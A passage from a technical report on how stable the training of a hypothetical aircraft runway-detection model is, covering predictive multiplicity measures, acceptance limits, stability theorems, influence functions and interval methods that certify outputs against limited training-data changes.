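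Frohnapfel and colleagues make the measure less sensitive to a single model that disagrees with the rest. For each input, they calculate a conflict ratio, which is the share of models in the minority. If nine runway detectors output "runway" and one outputs "no runway", the ratio is 0.1, and an even split gives 0.5. Their δ-ambiguity is the share of inputs whose ratio exceeds a chosen δ.

These measures need adapting for a stability analysis. Marx and colleagues consider every model of a given type that is nearly as accurate as the baseline, whether or not the training procedure would produce it. A stability analysis should use the models that the company's own algorithm produced, including the inaccurate ones. Researchers who study multiplicity often discard models that are much less accurate than the best one, which can hide instability. Apicella and colleagues found that varying the starting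 weights often left fewer models within the accuracy margin than varying the data order or dropout did, yet the models that remained disagreed more.

Scores can change even when outputs don't. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022), two almost equally good classifiers give the same yes-or-no answers everywhere, but one assigns a certain case a risk of 9.3% and the other 40%. The researchers record the range of scores that competing models give each input, and the share of inputs whose score moves by at least a threshold δ, which depends on the application. If the runway display shows a caution for any score below 0.7, the company could count the images whose scores cross 0.7 between runs. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) describes a more general measure, Hsu and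 Calmon's Rashomon capacity, which uses information theory to quantify how widely the models' predicted probabilities vary for one input.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines a "local discrepancy", which counts conflicts between models at random points near an input as well as at the input itself. This mixes the stability of the learning algorithm with the stability of the trained model, so a company using it would have trouble telling which one caused a bad result.

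Two models can also give the same answer on an image for different reasons. Apicella and colleagues list the input features that most affect each model's output and calculate how much the two lists overlap. They caution that low overlap doesn't prove that the models work differently inside. But if one runway detector seems to rely on edges and another on threshold stripes, the company has a reason to test both on images in which snow hides the edges.

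### Working back from the 3% limit

The 3% limit applies to the model that flies, and the company will test that model directly. The number of other runs that would have passed still matters, because a bad model sometimes passes by luck. Suppose the algorithm's good models have a true error rate of 2.5%, its bad ones have a rate of 3.3%, and a model passes if it makes at most 300 errors on 10,000 images. Almost every good model passes, and so do about 5% of the bad ones.

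| Share of runs that give a good model | Chance that a model which passed is bad |
|---|---|
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 83% | 1% |
| 95% | 0.3% |

If the assessor accepts a 1% chance that a model that passed is bad, at least 83% of runs must produce good models. If the bad models had an error rate of 3.1% instead, more of them would pass and the required share would rise to about 97%. A company that can't predict how bad its failures will be might therefore require 95% of retrained models to pass. It would have to calculate separately how many runs it needs to demonstrate this.

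The disagreement limit has to be below 6% to achieve anything, since two models that pass can't disagree on more than that. One way to choose it is to ask how many new errors the safety case can absorb. Suppose the company has studied all 300 errors of its original model and written operating limitations around them. From the definitions above, the share of images that only the retrained model gets wrong is

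b = (d + e₂ − e₁) / 2

where d is the disagreement rate. With both error rates at 3% and d at 2%, b is 1%. The retrained model then repeats 200 of the errors already studied and makes 100 new ones. If the safety assessment can tolerate 100 unexamined errors but no more, the limit is 2%.

A stricter limit makes sense for a new seed or software version than for resampled data. A new seed contains no information about runways, so any change it causes in the outputs is arbitrary. With resampled data, some outputs ought to change because the new images do contain information.

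Each operating condition needs its own limit, because a detector could make all 300 permitted errors in fog. The company could divide the 300 like this:

| Condition | Test images | Highest error rate | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 7,000 | 2% | 140 |
| Haze | 2,000 | 4% | 80 |
| Fog | 1,000 | 8% | 80 |
| All | 10,000 | 3% | 300 |

This division is only valid if the test images have the same mix of weather as the flights. It also permits a high error rate in fog because fog is rare, although a crew landing in fog is exposed to that full rate. The safety assessment may require a lower limit for fog, or the company may have to exclude fog from the operational design domain. A retrained model should count as passing only if it meets every limit. If each model had an independent 95% chance of meeting each of three limits, about 86% of models would meet all three.

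Errors can also differ in severity. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than misreading it as 30 mph. If missing a runway is more dangerous than reporting one that isn't there, the company should set a separate limit for each.

### Whether such levels are arbitrary

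An assessor might object, with some justification, that all these numbers are invented. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the evidence that an aircraft component needs but does not specify how much is sufficient for a given level of criticality. Some published thresholds are just conventions. For example, Lacasa and colleagues accept a division into training and test data if at least 95% of the test points pass a check of their distance from the training points, but they don't derive the 95% from any risk to an aircraft.

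An error rate of 3% also depends on who labelled the test images. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which one model's errors fell by a relative 30% when specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of majority vote. A fall of that size would take a runway detector's error rate from 3% to 2.1% without any change to the detector.

But the objection applies equally to the 3% limit, which nobody proposes to abandon. Hawkins and colleagues say such criteria can come from the performance of an existing system, from existing standards, or from the judgement of experts and users. The company could use the first source by counting how often two pilots disagree about the same images. The limits above also follow from premises that an assessor can dispute one at a time, such as the 1% chance of a bad model or the 100 unexamined errors, so there is less freedom in choosing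 the limits than it first seems.

The company can test how much its choice of limit matters by reporting its result at several limits. Marx and colleagues calculate their measures for every possible accuracy margin, so that readers needn't rely on one choice, and Apicella and colleagues use ten. If the runway detector passes with a disagreement limit of 1.5%, 2% or 2.5%, the exact number hardly matters. If it passes only at 2.5%, the company and the assessor have to discuss whether another 25 unexamined errors are tolerable. The company must still name one limit in advance as the acceptance level, because otherwise it could pick whichever one its algorithm meets.

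## Proving stability mathematically

Retraining a model ten or a hundred times tests only a few of the ways the training data could have differed. A mathematical proof covers all of them, but only for learning algorithms that meet its assumptions. The hypothetical runway company can get a useful proof if it trains a linear classifier on top of a fixed network. For a network trained end to end, the standard theorems give bounds too large to use, and there are reasons to doubt that a cleverer proof of the same kind would help.

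### Three definitions

Let S be a training set of n examples, S′ the same set with one example replaced, and f_S and f_S′ the models that the algorithm produces from them. All three definitions compare the losses of these two models, but they differ in which images the losses are computed on and what is averaged over.

Uniform stability is the strictest. An algorithm has uniform stability γ if

|ℓ(f_S, z) − ℓ(f_S′, z)| ≤ γ

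for every training set S, every replacement and every image z. Hypothesis stability only requires the average of this difference to be small, where the average runs over random training sets and random new images. On-average stability looks at the replaced example itself. It is the average amount by which the loss on an example rises when the algorithm no longer trains on it, so it is large when a model has memorised its training data.

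*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) defines stability by removing a training example instead of replacing it. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so if removing an example changes the loss by at most β, replacing one changes it by at most 2β.

The nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the most similar training image, is very stable by one definition and very unstable by another. If the company removes one of its 20,000 training images, the output on a random new image changes with a probability of at most 1 in 20,000, so hypothesis stability is excellent. But the output can change from right to wrong for a new image that closely resembles the removed one. Uniform stability measures this worst case, so it is as bad as it can be.

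Uniform stability is also useless if the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that γ can then only be 0 or 1, and that it is 0 only if the algorithm always returns the same classifier. Proofs for classifiers therefore use a loss that changes gradually with the classifier's score.

### From stability to a bound on the gap

The main theorem of Bousquet and Elisseeff applies to an algorithm whose loss always lies between 0 and M and changes by at most β when one example is removed. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of the training set,

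expected loss ≤ training loss + 2β + (4nβ + M) · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The proof has two steps. The first shows that the gap is small on average. A training image and a new image from the same source are interchangeable before we look at them, so we can swap them and retrain with the new image in the training set. The average gap therefore equals the average difference between the loss on an image when the algorithm has not trained on it and when it has. This difference is called on-average stability, and it can't exceed 2β.

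The second step shows that the gap is rarely far from its average. Replacing one training image changes the expected loss by at most 2β and the training loss by at most 2β + M/n, where M/n comes from the replaced image's own term. So the gap changes by at most c = 4β + M/n. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, applies to any quantity that depends on n independent inputs and changes by at most c when one of them changes. Such a quantity exceeds its average by more than c · √(n · ln(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ. Substituting c gives the last term of the theorem.

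Hypothesis stability gives a weaker result because it limits only an average, and rare cases can be much worse. Its bound grows with 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). With 20,000 examples, 99% confidence and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound allows a gap of 5 percentage points even for a perfectly stable algorithm.

### A linear classifier on frozen features

Suppose the runway company takes a network that somebody else trained on everyday photographs and uses it, unchanged, to turn each image into a list of numbers x, its features. The company trains only a list of weights w. The classifier outputs "runway" if the score w·x is positive. With labels y = 1 for a runway and y = −1 for none, training minimises

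(1/n) · Σ max(0, 1 − y · w·x) + λ‖w‖²

This is a support vector machine without the usual constant offset. Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether their proof extends to machines with the offset. Let κ be the maximum possible length of a feature vector. The company can rescale the features so that κ = 1.

The penalty λ‖w‖² makes this algorithm stable. Each image contributes only 1/n of the first term, while the penalty makes the objective curve upwards in every direction, so the minimum can't move far when one image disappears. If Δ is the change in w after image i is removed, the proof gives

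2λ‖Δ‖² ≤ (1/n) · |Δ·xᵢ| ≤ κ‖Δ‖/n

and so ‖Δ‖ ≤ κ/(2λn). The score of any image then changes by at most κ‖Δ‖, and the loss changes no faster than the score, which gives

β = κ²/(2λn)

With n = 20,000 and λ = 0.1, β is 0.00025. At 99% confidence the square root in the theorem is 0.0107, and the bound on the gap is 0.0005 + (20 + 1) × 0.0107, or about 0.23. That is far too large for a 3% limit on errors. With λ = 1 the bound falls to 0.00005 + (2 + 1) × 0.0107, or about 0.03.

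Even the smaller figure doesn't help, because the stronger penalty raises the training loss. Besides actual errors, this loss counts a fraction of an error for every image that has the right output but a score less than 1 away from zero. At the minimum, the gradient of the penalty (2λw) balances the average gradient from the images, which is at most κ in length, so w can't be longer than κ/(2λ). With λ = 1, no score can be more than 0.5 away from zero, so every image adds at least half an error. The theorem's upper bound on the error rate is then at least 53%.

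Bousquet and Elisseeff allow a threshold other than 1 for this count, but for any λ and threshold the company chooses in advance, the guaranteed error rate with 20,000 images is at least about 5.4%, even if the classifier separates the training images perfectly. Lowering the guaranteed rate to 3% would take at least 64,000 images. A test set of 10,000 separate images is far more informative. At the same confidence, a standard inequality limits the true error rate to at most 1.5 points above the measured one, without any assumption about how the company trained the classifier.

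For LM-11, EASA's objective on the stability of the learning algorithm, the company can use the bound on the scores directly, without a bound on the gap. With λ = 0.1, replacing one training image moves the score of any image by at most 2β = 0.0005. Replacing 200 images, or flipping 200 labels, moves it by at most 0.1, because the effects of the individual changes add up to no more than that. So an image whose score is further than 0.1 from zero keeps its output whichever 200 labels are wrong. If 9,900 of the 10,000 test images had such scores, no set of 200 labelling mistakes could change more than 1% of the outputs. Retraining couldn't establish this, because there are too many ways to choose 200 labels out of 20,000 to test them all.

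The guarantee depends on everything else being fixed. If the company fine-tunes the feature network on the same 20,000 images, the features change with the data and the proof no longer applies. The proof also doesn't apply if the company uses those images to choose λ, because a small change in the data could then change the value chosen.

### Sharper theorems

The average gap is at most γ, but the 2002 theorem multiplies γ by roughly √n to get a bound that holds with high probability. For an algorithm with γ = 1/√n, that bound doesn't shrink as the data set grows. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, replaced this term with one proportional to √γ, and a year later they reduced it to γ times some logarithmic factors. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed one of these factors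 with a much shorter proof. They also explain why the original argument is loose. The gap is a sum of n contributions, one per training example. In a stable algorithm these are only weakly correlated, so they partly cancel, but the 2002 argument would give the same bound if all n were identical.

In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the remaining factor of log n in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. For a fixed level of confidence, their bound is γ + 1/√n, up to constants. It can't be improved much, because *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) had already shown that some uniformly stable algorithms have a gap of that order.

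"Sharper" refers to how the bounds behave as n grows, and the constants can outweigh that at realistic sizes. For the linear classifier above, at 99% confidence, the bounds on the gap are:

| Theorem | Main term in γ | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | γ√n | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Feldman and Vondrak (2018) | √γ | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Bousquet and colleagues | γ log n | above 1 | 0.48 |
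| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | γ | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The oldest theorem gives the best figure in both columns, but the newest would give the best one on a larger data set with the same γ. With two million images and γ = 0.0005, the 2002 bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative, while the 2026 bound is about 0.21. All four theorems take γ as given. For a neural network, someone would first have to prove that γ is small, which is much harder than for a linear classifier.

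### Following two runs of gradient descent

The proof for the linear classifier relies on the company finding the exact minimum. Network training stops short of a minimum, so *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) analyses the training steps instead. It compares two runs of stochastic gradient descent on data sets that differ in one example. Both runs use the same seed, so they start from the same weights and pick examples in the same order. The proof tracks the distance D between the weights of the two runs.

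The proof needs three assumptions about the loss on each example, as a function of the weights. The loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys. Its slope is never steeper than L, the Lipschitz constant. It is also smooth, which means that the slope changes by at most s for each unit of distance the weights move. The learning rate η must be at most 2/s. For now, each step uses a single example.

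1. At the start, D = 0.
2. With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that both data sets contain. Both runs then descend the same bowl, and with η ≤ 2/s the step can't move them further apart.
3. With probability 1/n, a step uses the example that differs. Each run moves by at most ηL, possibly in opposite directions, so D grows by at most 2ηL.
4. The average growth per step is therefore at most 2ηL/n, and after T steps the average of D is at most 2ηLT/n.
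5. The loss on any image changes by at most L for each unit of distance, so

γ ≤ 2L²ηT/n

Logistic regression on the frozen features meets all three assumptions with L = 1. Ten passes through the data take T = 10n steps, so with η = 0.01 the bound is 2 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.2. The size of the data set cancels out because ten passes use each image equally often however many there are, so a company with two million images would also get 0.2. More data improves the bound only if the company makes fewer passes or lowers the learning rate.

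With 50 images to a batch, the differing image has a fiftieth of the influence on any step that includes it, so the same argument gives a bound of 0.004 for ten passes. But ten passes now take only a fiftieth as many steps, so the training may have made far less progress. If the company raises the learning rate fifty-fold to compensate, the bound is 0.2 again. The bound depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, which also limits how far the weights can move from where they started.

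A penalty on the weights removes the bound's dependence on training time. The penalised loss curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, so each shared step pulls the two runs closer together. Hardt and colleagues show that γ is then at most 2L²/(μn). This bound has the same form as the one for the linear classifier, and for the same reason.

### Without convexity or smoothness

The loss of a neural network isn't convex in its weights, so two runs near the top of a ridge can descend opposite sides even when they use the same example. Each step on a shared example can multiply the distance between their weights by up to 1 + ηs. With η = 0.01 and s = 1, the distance can grow by up to 1% per step, which over 200,000 steps could compound to a factor with more than 800 digits.

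To keep this under control, Hardt and colleagues assume that the learning rate falls quickly, so that at step t it is at most c/t. They also use the fact that the two runs are identical until they reach the example that differs. The chance that this happens within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. If it happens later, the learning rate is already low and the distance has less time to grow. For a loss between 0 and 1, this gives

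γ ≤ t₀/n + (2L² / (s(n − 1))) · (T/t₀)^(sc)

and one can choose the t₀ that makes the right-hand side smallest. With L = s = c = 1, n = 20,000 and ten passes, the best t₀ is about 630 and the bound is 0.06. But if s is 10 instead of 1, the bound rises to 3.9, which is meaningless for a loss that can't exceed 1. The learning rate in this example would also have to fall to 1/20,000 by the end of the first pass, much faster than in ordinary training.

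Hardt and colleagues tested how much their theory overestimates instability. They trained pairs of networks with the same seed on data that differed in one example, using three image data sets and one of English text. The distance between the weights grew more slowly than in proportion to the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. The weights of an image network diverged considerably more when the changed example came at the start of each pass instead of the end, which agrees with Kwok and colleagues' later finding that early disturbances matter most. The networks date from the early 2010s, and the experiments measured weights and generalisation gaps rather than the share of images on which the two models disagreed. Still, the results suggest that real training can be much more stable than the theorem guarantees.

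The smoothness assumption also fails for many networks, because a common building block, max(0, x), has a kink at zero. A kink can separate two runs even when the loss is convex. With the loss |w| and a learning rate of 0.01, a run at w = 0.001 moves to −0.009 and a run at −0.001 moves to 0.009, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018. For a convex loss, each step that both runs take on the same loss can add up to (2ηL)² to the squared distance, so after T steps the distance can reach 2ηL√T. With η = 0.01, L = 1 and 200,000 steps, this is about 9, compared with 0.2 in the smooth case.

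Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) proved bounds of order η√T + ηT/n for this case in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*. They also constructed examples in which the distance grows that fast, so a better proof can't remove the √T term. The company would have to lower the learning rate instead.

### Networks that can fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) demonstrated a more basic obstacle in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They gave random labels to the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Standard networks still learned to reproduce the random label of every training image. On new images they did no better than chance, an error rate of 90%.

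The gap in that experiment was therefore 90 percentage points. The average gap can't exceed γ, so γ is at least 0.9 for that training procedure. Uniform stability covers every possible data set, so γ is the same when the labels are real and the network generalises well, and no valid proof can show that it is below 0.9.

A company can avoid this conclusion by using a training procedure that couldn't fit random labels, for example by penalising the weights heavily or stopping early. Bousquet and Elisseeff had already observed that a uniformly stable algorithm has to accept a significant number of training errors. The company can also use a weaker definition of stability, such as hypothesis stability or on-average stability. These depend on where the data come from, so an algorithm can be stable on real photographs but unstable on random labels. For models that fit their training data perfectly,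 Bousquet and colleagues suggest comparing the expected loss with the leave-one-out error (the error on each training example when the algorithm trains without it). They add that proving useful stability results for realistic algorithms of this kind needs more work.

### Rare cases that have to be memorised

Feldman (2020) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that for some data an accurate algorithm cannot be uniformly stable. Many datasets contain a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones, and a rare kind may appear only once in the training set. The training set then doesn't show whether that single example is typical of its kind or mislabelled. If the algorithm ignores it, the algorithm will probably do badly on later examples of the same kind.

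Suppose the runway company's data include 1,000 rare kinds of scene, such as a runway crossed by a road, and each kind makes up one image in 20,000. About 368 of these kinds will appear exactly once among the 20,000 training images, and together they account for 1.84% of new images. If one example is enough to learn a kind, an algorithm that memorises these 368 images gets all of that 1.84% right, while one that ignores them and guesses gets half of it wrong. This adds 0.92 percentage points to its error rate, almost a third of the permitted 3%.

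But if the algorithm memorises an image, its output for that image and others of its kind depends on whether the image was in the training set. Without the image, the algorithm can only guess, so γ is at least about 0.5. Hypothesis stability is barely worse, because each rare kind makes up so few of the new images.

How much this matters depends on the length of the tail, which is a property of the data, not the algorithm. The company may be able to shorten the tail by collecting more images of rare scenes or by excluding some scenes from the operational design domain. The argument also assumes that one example teaches the algorithm something about similar examples. Where it doesn't, memorising the example makes the algorithm less stable without making it more accurate. An assessor who demanded a very small γ for a network would in effect be asking the company to show that its data have no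 important long tail.

### The edge of stability

The convex proof requires a learning rate of at most 2/s. Above that limit, gradient descent can also fail to converge, as it did on the loss w² with a learning rate of 1.1. An engineer could presumably satisfy the condition by choosing a low enough learning rate.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that networks tend to undo this choice, as they reported in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They trained networks with a fixed learning rate, using the whole training set at every step, and tracked the sharpness, which is the greatest curvature of the training loss at the current weights. It typically rose during training until it reached about 2/η and then hovered just above that value. The loss went up and down over short periods but kept falling over longer ones. ("Stability" in their title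 refers to convergence, not to the effect of changed data.)

With η = 0.01, the sharpness would settle at about 200. A lower learning rate would let it climb higher. The constant s in the proofs is at least as large as the sharpness, so a network in this state is at or beyond the limit on the learning rate. The non-convex proof has no such limit, but with ηs = 2, under its bound every shared step could triple the distance between the runs. Cohen and colleagues' main experiments used the full training set at each step, and with small batches the sharpness doesn't settle so neatly at 2/η. An applicant still can't simply assume a small s, and would have to establish a limit that holds for all the weights the training might pass through.

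Recent theory has not removed these obstacles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, still warns that uniform stability can be "too strong for large nonconvex models". The 2026 bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen doesn't change that, because a network that can fit random labels has a γ close to 1, which makes any bound based on γ uninformative.

### Changed data and a changed seed

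All these theorems are about changes to the training data. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) extended the theory to algorithms that make random choices, but it still defines stability as how much the trained model depends on the data. Hardt and colleagues average the loss over all seeds before comparing the two data sets, and their proof uses the same seed for both runs.

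An algorithm can therefore have perfect uniform stability even if its output depends entirely on the seed. For example, an algorithm could ignore the images and return a classifier that always answers "runway" if the seed is even and "no runway" if it is odd. Replacing training images never changes the result, so γ = 0, but an even and an odd seed give classifiers that disagree on every image.

The seed's effect on the penalised linear classifier needs a separate argument. The objective has only one minimum, so any run that gets close enough to it gives nearly the same classifier, whatever initial weights and data order the seed produces. Rounding differences between processors are also harmless, because later steps don't amplify them. Neither argument applies to a network trained end to end. Its loss has many minima, and a small disturbance early in training can determine which one a run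 reaches, so the company has to measure the seed's effect by retraining.

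## Bounding how changed training data alters one model

The stability theorems guarantee so little for neural networks because they have to hold for every possible data set, including one with random labels. The runway company has one data set and will install one model, so it can ask the narrower question of how much this model would change if some of its training images had been different. Influence functions estimate this quickly, even for large networks, but give no guarantee. Interval methods give a guarantee, but so far only for small networks or the last layers of larger ones.

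### Estimating the effect of one image

Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss. If one training image zᵢ now counts slightly more than the others, the minimum moves slightly, and the loss on a test image z changes with it. The influence function is the rate of that change:

I(zᵢ, z) = −∇ℓ(z; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

The gradient on the right measures how the loss on zᵢ changes with each weight. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse converts that gradient into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat. The gradient on the left converts the change in the weights into a change in the test loss. Because zᵢ contributes 1/n of the average training loss, the predicted change in the test loss from removing it is −I(zᵢ, z)/n. Koh and Liang brought this formula from statistics to machine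 learning in 2017.

We can check the approximation on the ridge regression with five points and λ = 5, whose slope was 0.917. With half the squared error as the loss, the total curvature is 60 and the gradient at the point (3, 3) is −3 × (3 − 2.75) = −0.75. For removing this point, the formula gives a change in slope of −0.75/60 = −0.0125. Refitting without it gives a slope of 46/51, a change of −0.0147. The estimate is 15% too small because the formula uses the curvature of the full data set, including the 9 out of 60 that came from the removed point. One image among 20,000 usually contributes a much smaller share.

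The formula is attractive because it requires only the finished model, whereas measuring the effect of removing each runway image would take 20,000 training runs.

### What the formula estimates in a deep network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction, and that training has reached that minimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that modern networks violate these conditions because their loss has many minima and training usually stops at weights that are not at any of them. H may then have no inverse, which leaves the formula undefined.

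Researchers therefore replace H with a related matrix that never curves downwards (the Gauss–Newton matrix) and add a small constant λ to its diagonal so that an inverse exists. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the result is a first-order estimate of the answer to a different question. Starting from the finished weights θₛ, it estimates which new weights θ would minimise

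(1/n) · Σ D(new outputs, old outputs) + ε · ℓ(zᵢ; θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θₛ‖²

where D measures how far the outputs on each training image have moved, and a negative ε makes zᵢ count for less. So the formula describes a nudge to the finished detector that makes it fit one image slightly worse while its other outputs and its weights stay nearly the same. Retraining without that image starts again from the initial weights, so it can end in a different solution, as in Kwok and colleagues' experiments. A nudge at the end can't reproduce that.

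Tests of influence estimates against retraining have given mixed results. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports fairly accurate estimates for small, shallow image networks, frequent errors for the 50-layer ResNet-50, and very imprecise estimates on the large ImageNet collection. Accuracy also depended on the penalty on the weights and the choice of test images. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the cause still unclear and re-examined how such estimates are validated. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still concludes that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

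The scores can also change when the test image changes. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows for a simple network that this sensitivity grows with the number of input dimensions, which is large for camera images.

For LM-11, the company would want to know the effect of groups of images, such as 200 with wrong labels. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) studies estimates for groups, but it compares them with the nudged model rather than a retrained one, so good agreement is little evidence of what retraining would do.

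### How much the scores depend on the seed

Checking an influence score against retraining is harder than it sounds, because retraining adds noise of its own. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) splits a model's output on a test image into two parts:

output(S, r) = F(S) + noise(S, r)

F(S) is the average output over all seeds r for training set S. Researchers commonly estimate it by averaging five or more runs. Many methods for calculating the scores are also random, so researchers average several repetitions of those too.

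Five runs may be far too few to detect a small effect. Suppose a runway image's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing 200 training images lowers its average by 0.02. With five runs on each data set, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.1 × √(2/5), or 0.063, about three times the effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 200 runs on each data set.

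The average output over training runs can also hide an important change. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) predict how the distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data. They identify training examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean. For example, removing one snow scene might leave a test image's average score at 0.7 but widen the range across seeds from 0.65–0.75 to 0.4–1.0. They also derive influence functions from this framework without assuming convexity, as a limit of differentiating through the training steps. This gives the formula a better theoretical basis in deep networks, but it doesn't make individual estimates accurate.

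*MAGIC* (2025) instead holds the randomness fixed, so only changes to the data can change the model. This suits a company that wants to know about the specific model it will install. However, the result applies to only one seed, and another seed could make a different image influential.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends separating the quantity of interest from the method of estimating it, which is also good advice for a certification file. An applicant who reports influence scores should state whether the scores describe the average over seeds, retraining with the original seed, or a small adjustment to the finished model.

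### Carrying a set of weights through training

Interval methods replace the estimate with a guarantee. For every weight, a program keeps a lower and an upper limit that hold whatever allowed change somebody makes to the data. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, call their version abstract gradient training. If at most k images in a batch may change, it works like this:

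1. At the start, both limits of every weight equal its initial value.
2. For each image in the batch, the program calculates the lowest and highest gradient that any weights within the limits could produce. It does this for the original image and label, and again for every allowed change to them.
3. For each weight, it adds up the limits for the original images, adds the k largest extra effects that changed images could have, and divides by the batch size. This gives the lowest and highest possible average gradient.
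4. The new lower limit is the old one minus η times the highest gradient, and the new upper limit is the old one minus η times the lowest.
5. After the last step, the program calculates the range of outputs that weights within the final limits could give on each test image. If "runway" wins throughout that range, no allowed change could have altered the output.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calls such an output "certified stable", or "certified correct" if it is also right.

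The guarantee assumes that the initial weights, data order and hyperparameters stay the same, and that each changed image keeps the original's place in its batch. If the company wants to allow arbitrary replacement images, it must also cap every entry of each image's gradient, because otherwise one image could change the weights by an unlimited amount. The cap changes the learning algorithm, so the company would have to train the real model with the cap too.

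### Two steps by hand

Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and one training example whose label y should be 1 but could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. The loss is (w − y)²/2, so the gradient is w − y. The learning rate is 0.5.

In the first step, the gradient lies between 0 − 1.1 = −1.1 and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, so the exact range of the new weight is 0.45 to 0.55.

In the second step, the lowest gradient is 0.45 − 1.1 = −0.65 and the highest is 0.55 − 0.9 = −0.35. The new lower limit is 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.625, and the upper is 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.875. But w is exactly 0.75y after two steps, so it lies between 0.675 and 0.825. To reach 0.625, the weight would have to be 0.45 where the update subtracts from it and 0.55 inside the gradient, with the label at 0.9 in both places.

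| Steps | Weights that training can reach | Interval limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.675 to 0.825 | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.90 to 1.10 | −4.67 to 6.67 |

Suppose the model outputs "runway" when 2w is above 1.3. After two steps, every reachable weight gives "runway", since 2w is at least 1.35. The interval only guarantees that 2w is at least 1.25, so the program can't certify the output. The program can therefore miss outputs that are safe from change, although every output it does certify is safe.

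### Why the intervals widen

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), who developed a similar method called *FullCert*, trace the problem to subtraction. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so the limits on a weight can never move closer together. In this example, gradient descent halves the distance between two runs at every step, yet the interval grows by more than half. The stability proof for a penalised convex loss relied on runs moving closer together in this way, which interval arithmetic does not capture. Rewriting the update as 0.5w + 0.5y would avoid the problem here, but a deep network has no such simple rearrangement.

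Networks also loosen the bounds in other ways. The program picks the k worst images separately for each weight, although a real mistake affects the same images for every weight. It also lets k images change in every batch, even if only k in the whole data set can. Sosnin and colleagues warn that the bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth. Useful guarantees therefore often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than normal training uses.

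### What the methods have certified

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which they can guarantee a correct output.

| Work | Task | What they trained within the limits | Allowed change | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | two interleaved half-circles, 1,000 points | a three-layer network | every coordinate by 0.001 | 75% certified accuracy |
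| Lorenz and colleagues | handwritten 1s and 7s, 9,831 images | a three-layer network | every pixel by 0.0001 | 60% certified accuracy |
| Sosnin and colleagues | normal or abnormal retinal scans | the last layer of a small image network | about 600 labels per batch of 6,000 | the accuracy the model had before this training |

Lorenz and colleagues also allowed the test inputs to change by the same amount, which makes their task harder. Even so, 60% is little better than guessing, and ordinary classifiers separate the two digits almost perfectly. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the allowed change was only about a fortieth of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

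The guarantee depends on the seed. Lorenz and colleagues trained two-layer networks on the half-circles with ten seeds. At an allowed change of 0.001, they certified 82% on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. At 0.1, the average fell to 37% and the standard deviation rose to 15 points.

The retinal result is more encouraging and closer to the runway problem. Sosnin and colleagues first trained the network without the rarest disease, then froze its early layers and trained only the last one on a mixture that included that disease. They also fine-tuned the final layers of a network that predicts steering angles from road images, where the guaranteed error rose quickly as the possible labelling errors grew larger. The calculation typically took less than twice as long as ordinary training. But on handwritten digits, a method that trains thousands of models on separate parts of the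 data and combines their votes gave stronger guarantees in every setting they compared.

### Exact answers for very small models

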